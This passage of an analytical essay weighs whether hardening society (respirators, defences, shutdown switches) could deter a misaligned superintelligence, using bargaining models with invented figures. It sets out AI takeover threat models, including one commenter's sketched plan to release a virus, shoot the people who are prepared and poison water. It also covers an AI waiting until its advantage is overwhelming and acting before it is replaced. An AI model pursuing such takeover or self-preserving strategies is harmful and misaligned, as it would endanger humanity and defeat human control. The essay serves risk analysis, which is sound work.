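With invented values of 100 for S, 30 for T and 10 for s, the AI will tax the miners if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it doesn't age and can back itself up. He argues that even an AI with only one chance to steal might have to pay in advance if humans refused to mine more than they needed for themselves.

These results depend on humans doing the mining. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with robots, its later income might be 40 a year instead of 10. That is more than the tax of 30, so it would take everything no matter how patient it was. Thompson accepts that an AI might not need human inputs, but thinks it would then have little reason to steal, and that humans might be able to pay it to limit accidental damage. He doesn't explain why it wouldn't want the land under their cities. The argument about refusing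 to work also ignores the possibility that the AI would threaten to kill anyone who refused.

The outcome Thompson describes isn't very comforting either, because a single AI would have taken over completely, even if it ruled fairly sensibly. He says the same logic applies to slavery, since the AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these made its slaves more productive.

The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that AIs are somewhat nice, that defences stop runaway systems early on, and that Earth becomes a protected zone while AIs develop the rest of the solar system. It still predicts that most biological humans will die out within 10 to 80 years, and calls the 80-year figure very unrealistic.

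The reason is selection among AIs, which can copy and modify themselves. At least some will try to grab as many resources as possible, and those will end up with more resources and more descendants, which will tend to do the same. At first there is plenty of unclaimed material, so AIs give up little by leaving Earth alone. Once they are using the rest of the solar system, Earth is an obvious exception. AIs might also go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in a single year, so the AIs that made the agreement might no longer be the ones deciding whether to keep it.

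Thompson's patient ruler spares people today to collect more from them later. Having many rivals is a serious problem for an AI in that position, because it can't be sure it will ever collect. Thompson thinks competition protects humans because AIs would compete for their output, while the essay argues that competition eventually kills them because AIs would compete for the space and materials humans take up. Thompson's view fits a period when human work still matters, and the essay's fits the period after that.

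The essay's prediction assumes that no single coalition is in charge, and its author accepts that superintelligences that cared about humans could solve the problem by agreeing early to restrain the others. The range of 10 to 80 years is a guess, made with only moderate confidence. One commenter added that if a region could be defended perfectly, or wasn't worth attacking, its inhabitants would lose the rest of the universe but could survive. The commenter doubted that such a defence was possible, and air filters would be little use against an AI that could block the Sun.

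A settlement that lasted only 20 years would still be worth a great deal to the people who lived through it. They could also use the time to work on alignment, which the essay's author thinks has to succeed before the AIs that care about humans lose their influence.

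## Does the argument survive a very large gap in ability?

An AI has a reason to settle only if it would lose something by fighting, and against a weak enough opponent it might lose almost nothing. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power and writes that strategic models of conflict don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". The AIs he has in mind could launch cyber, drone or biological attacks but would still face hard decisions about how to deal with people. A superintelligence might be far more powerful than these AIs.

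### The ant-hill in the formulas

In the bargaining model, humans can hold out for at most 1 − p + c_A, which is the AI's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting. As p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0, this share approaches 0. The first two rows below come from the earlier worked example, and the others, also invented, continue the trend:

| Case | p | c_A | Most that humans could hold out for |
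|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened world | 0.85 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Unhardened world | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Larger gap in ability | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Far larger gap | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.0002% |

Humans, like the ants, could lose everything in a fight however large the gap, so a deal would still be worth a lot to them. But the AI would gain so little from a deal that it might not bother to negotiate. In the third row, fighting leaves the AI only 0.2% short of the total. If talking to humans and checking that they kept their word used up 0.3% of the total, the AI would do better to fight.

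Diminishing returns don't help humans much at these odds. With the square-root utility used earlier and no losses from the fighting itself, the AI would accept a share of p², so humans could keep 1 − p². This equals (1 − p)(1 + p), which is just under twice the AI's chance of losing when p is close to 1. At p = 0.999, humans could keep about 0.2%. An AI that wants hardly anything beyond what it has would need better odds before attacking, but even Thornley's example AI would attack if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

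Humans might need only a tiny share of resources to live on, though. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so in theory a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything should deter an AI from attacking Earth if it could have the rest of the solar system. But this works only while an attack on Earth would put everything at risk, which probably means before the AI has spread into space. Until then, Earth is worth far more to the AI than a billionth of the total, because all the factories are there.

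### Why a superintelligence might be at the limit

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect a war with a superintelligence to be as one-sided as a chess match between the best human player and a modern program. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the website Lawfare. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons usually fire, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and use science that humans haven't discovered.

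Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. If they are right about the size of the gap, hardening would improve humanity's defenses too little to change the outcome.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't claim to know how the AI would win. Adler's review explains the book's distinction between hard calls, which depend on details nobody can know in advance, and easy calls about where things will end up. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

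Demski's objection, that a superintelligence would use an attack missing from any list people could make, is an easy call in this sense. The bargaining model can make it more precise. Let u be the chance that the AI finds an attack that gets around every defence, and q its chance of winning if it has to use methods people have prepared for. Then

p = u + (1 − u)q

Perfect defences against every known attack would reduce q to zero, but they can't reduce p below u. If u is 0.5, humans can still improve their position a lot. If u is 0.99, even perfect defences let humans demand at most 1% plus the AI's cost of fighting.

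The AI could also combine several attacks, as in a plan Viliam sketched in the discussion that Kokotajlo opened. The AI would first make preparing for disasters look ridiculous, and keep a list of everybody who owned a filter anyway. When it released the virus, it would also shoot the people on the list, and it might poison the water supply. A few survivors in bunkers wouldn't matter, because they couldn't rebuild an economy without the AI noticing. The plan relies on Viliam's guess that fewer than 1% of people would be prepared. It would be much harder to carry out if half the population owned respirators.

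### Why it might not be

Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a superhuman AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could make each of these steps harder, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories. Billions of humans, and potentially billions of capable AI agents, would also want to stop any single AI from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other AIs on humanity's side. Kraus thinks this may be easier than they expect, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

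The chess comparison has its own problems. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are. In chess, both players can see every piece, and a program can practise against itself millions of times, whereas an AI can't fight millions of practice wars against real humans.

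A superintelligence could win a war with imperfect predictions if they were better than its opponents'. But to be at the ant-hill limit, it would have to be almost certain of winning before it started, which is hard with an attack that nobody has ever tried.

Chess players also start with equal forces, but a human who starts with enough extra pieces will beat even the best program. People currently have a large advantage of this kind, because they control nearly all of the world's weapons, factories and laboratories. Hardening could help them keep that advantage longer.

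Physical limits matter mostly because they slow an AI down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human scientists would need ten years to develop a new weapon, eight for thinking and two for experiments and construction. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about three days, but the rest would still take two years, so it would be only about five times as fast overall. If better simulations let it skip three-quarters of the experiments and construction, it would need about six months.

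Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to find savings like these. They argue that it would learn as much as possible from existing data, design its technology with large safety margins to allow for what it didn't know, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the speed-ups could be very large but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like the microscopic self-replicating factories in the Sable story, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

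The laws of physics are a weaker protection. *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the laws of physics and the time an AI would need to develop decisive technology among the topics of that chapter, "We'd Lose". Physics allowed aircraft and nuclear weapons, though both once seemed out of reach. People could probably find a large robot army because it needs a lot of energy and gives off heat, but a laboratory that makes pathogens can fit inside an ordinary building.

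### Attack and defence with better technology

Technology improves for defenders too. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that defence would not be at a substantial disadvantage even once capabilities reach their limit. He also thinks it might be possible to win a war against a rogue AI that is a good deal more capable than humans. In his view, this depends heavily on which AIs the defenders can use, since those might be misaligned too.

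The defences Greenblatt has in mind could be extreme. Everyone might have to live inside a laboratory of the highest biosafety level, the kind used for the deadliest germs, or give up their bodies and live as computer emulations. If weapons could destroy any fixed place, living on a planet would be too dangerous. People would have to keep moving quickly and unpredictably, with accelerations that a human body can't survive. He notes that the world could avoid all this by preventing a rogue superintelligence from existing for long.

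Greenblatt's guess is about attackers and defenders who both have extremely advanced technology. He is much more pessimistic about the period before that. In a debate about mirror bacteria, he thought that 50 experts with ten years and substantial funding could probably make them and kill most of humanity. He thought that keeping deaths below 30% might take more than 5,000 experts, or over a hundred defenders for every attacker. The person he was debating expected the bacteria to be too hard to make, and thought that people would eventually find a countermeasure. If Greenblatt is right, defence is possible only while humans and the AIs they can trust do far more of the world's research than the attacker does.

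Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, which is one reason he wants governments to control its development jointly. He accepts that defences could turn a single decisive strike into a messier war, but he still expects the AI's robot army to win. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another while AI was improving fastest. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning one to put a company more than three months behind.

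Davidson was more optimistic. He argued that if defences work as Buterin suggests, a world in which only one company solves alignment is much safer than it looks. He saw this as a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project, because that project might fail to solve alignment.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to prove it wrong by looking at three known dangers:

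| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland |
| Pathogens | Possibly, if the AI combined several | The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide | Yes, with a few hundred megatons | The AI would have to arrange production on an industrial scale without inspectors finding out |

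Extinction is so difficult to cause because even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and be able to keep running without human maintainers.

The last of these is the dependence on human labour that gives people leverage now. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down". RAND also considered combined attacks. For example, a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres.

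The study covers an attacker that aims to kill everyone and uses known methods. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, disputed both assumptions in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason for a superintelligence to limit itself to three methods humans had thought of. It also pointed out that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it needed to kill the rest.

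The second criticism is more damaging to a defense of hardening based on RAND's findings. In the bargaining model, the AI's odds of winning are the odds of a takeover, and 800,000 scattered survivors don't prevent one. In Greenblatt's example, an AI starts with only 0.1% of the world's resources. If it destroys 99.95% of its opponents, the survivors have about 0.05% of the original total, so the AI has twice as much as everybody else combined and can outgrow them.

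But Rotterdam also shows why protection matters in a surrender. The Dutch gave up because they expected more cities to burn and had no way to prevent it. If their cities had been hard to burn, the same threat would have been much weaker. The Dutch also had allies who freed them five years later, whereas humanity as a whole would have no such allies.

### Three sizes of gap

Gavin Runeblade, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, suggested that arguments about how an AI would attack are really arguments about how much smarter it would be. An example with three sizes of gap shows how much depends on this. All the numbers are invented. They apply if the first AI powerful enough to attempt a takeover turns out to be misaligned:

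| Gap in ability | Probability | Humans keep, without hardening | Humans keep, with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Very large | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Hardening doesn't help if the gap is very large, because the AI takes everything either way. It also makes no difference if the gap is small, because people can shut the AI down without it. Hardening matters when the gap is in between. The AI is then like the one in the earlier example that holds 80%, which attacks an unhardened world but leaves a hardened one alone.

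On average, humans keep 30% without hardening and 36% with it. If there is a 40% chance that the AI is misaligned in the first place, hardening is worth 40% of that difference, or 2.4 percentage points. In general,

value of hardening = chance of misalignment × chance of the middle band × share saved there

Now suppose the same money could go to alignment research instead, and that humans keep everything if the AI is aligned. Preventing misalignment then raises what humans keep from an average of 30% to 100%, so each percentage point off the chance of misalignment is worth 0.7 points. Alignment research is the better choice if it would lower that chance by more than about 3.4 points (2.4 ÷ 0.7). The answer changes a lot with the probability of the middle band:

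| Chance of small, middle and very large gap | Value of hardening | Alignment is better if it cuts the chance of misalignment by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 5%, 65% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably choose something like the top row, or an even smaller middle band. They expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. Kraus thinks they may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump after some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew. He considers such a jump far from certain. If AI improves more smoothly, it will spend longer in the middle band.

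However, a misaligned AI could wait until the gap was very large. The middle band matters only if something forces the AI to choose earlier, such as a plan to replace it or a rival that is catching up. Inspections and regular retraining could also force an earlier choice, which would make hardening more valuable.

The example also treats keeping 20% as a fifth as good as keeping everything. Most people would disagree, because they care far more about whether they and their children survive than about who owns distant galaxies. If keeping a fifth were 80% as good as keeping everything, hardening would be worth 9.6 points in the middle row, and alignment research would have to cut the chance of misalignment by about 14 points to match it. Someone who cares mainly about the very long-term future might value a fifth at 20% of the whole, or less if the settlement wouldn't last. Finnveden similarly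 said that anyone whose plan relies on giving AIs a large part of the future should admit how much it gives up.

Nobody knows what a given sum would do for alignment, whereas Snyder-Beattie estimates that respirators for essential workers would cost $300 million, though respirators alone wouldn't create the hardened world of the example. Mask factories also employ few people who could be doing alignment research, but a company that puts its best AI researchers on cyber defence may well be taking them away from alignment.

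### False confidence

Hardening could do harm if it made people careless. A government with full warehouses might let a company release an AI that it would otherwise have blocked. In the example, hardening is worth 2.4 points when the chance of misalignment is 40%. If carelessness raised that chance to 44%, humans would end up slightly worse off than with no hardening.

Vermeer's article shows how this might happen. He explains how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, then argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He does support AI safety research. The Existential Risk Observatory considered RAND's approach irresponsible, and a politician could easily use a stockpile of respirators to make the same argument with less care.

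In a similar dispute about cars, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules led people to drive more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research has mostly found that seat belts save many lives even if some drivers take more risks. But drivers can learn from the accidents they see, whereas people who trusted their defences too much against a superintelligence might have no chance to correct the mistake.

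Defences could also make people more careful. A government that hands out masks because of AI is telling the public that it takes the danger seriously. The worst case would be a programme that politicians announce and never finish, since it would reassure people without protecting them. Yudkowsky's complaint about the years after COVID suggests this could happen. He pointed out that even a pandemic didn't lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences.

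The usual answer to the objections that hardening wastes money and creates false confidence is that it also protects against threats from people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: humans could lose control of AI, or they could use it to make biological, chemical or other weapons. Terrorists with a capable AI can still catch diseases and run out of money. Vermeer similarly recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, because these would reduce the risk of extinction whatever the cause.

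Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that people use AI to make a weapon that destroys a fifth of everything of value, and that hardening would halve the damage. Halving the damage adds one point to the value of hardening (10% × 20% × 50%), however large the gap between humans and a superintelligence is. Deterring an AI added only 0.4 points in the most pessimistic row, so most of the value of hardening there comes from protection against people.

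That is a good reason to pay for hardening, but it doesn't show that hardening would affect a superintelligence's choices. It also supports a somewhat different set of measures. Screening DNA orders is mainly useful against terrorists, and a hand-operated power switch at a data centre is mainly useful against an AI, while respirators for essential workers would help against both.
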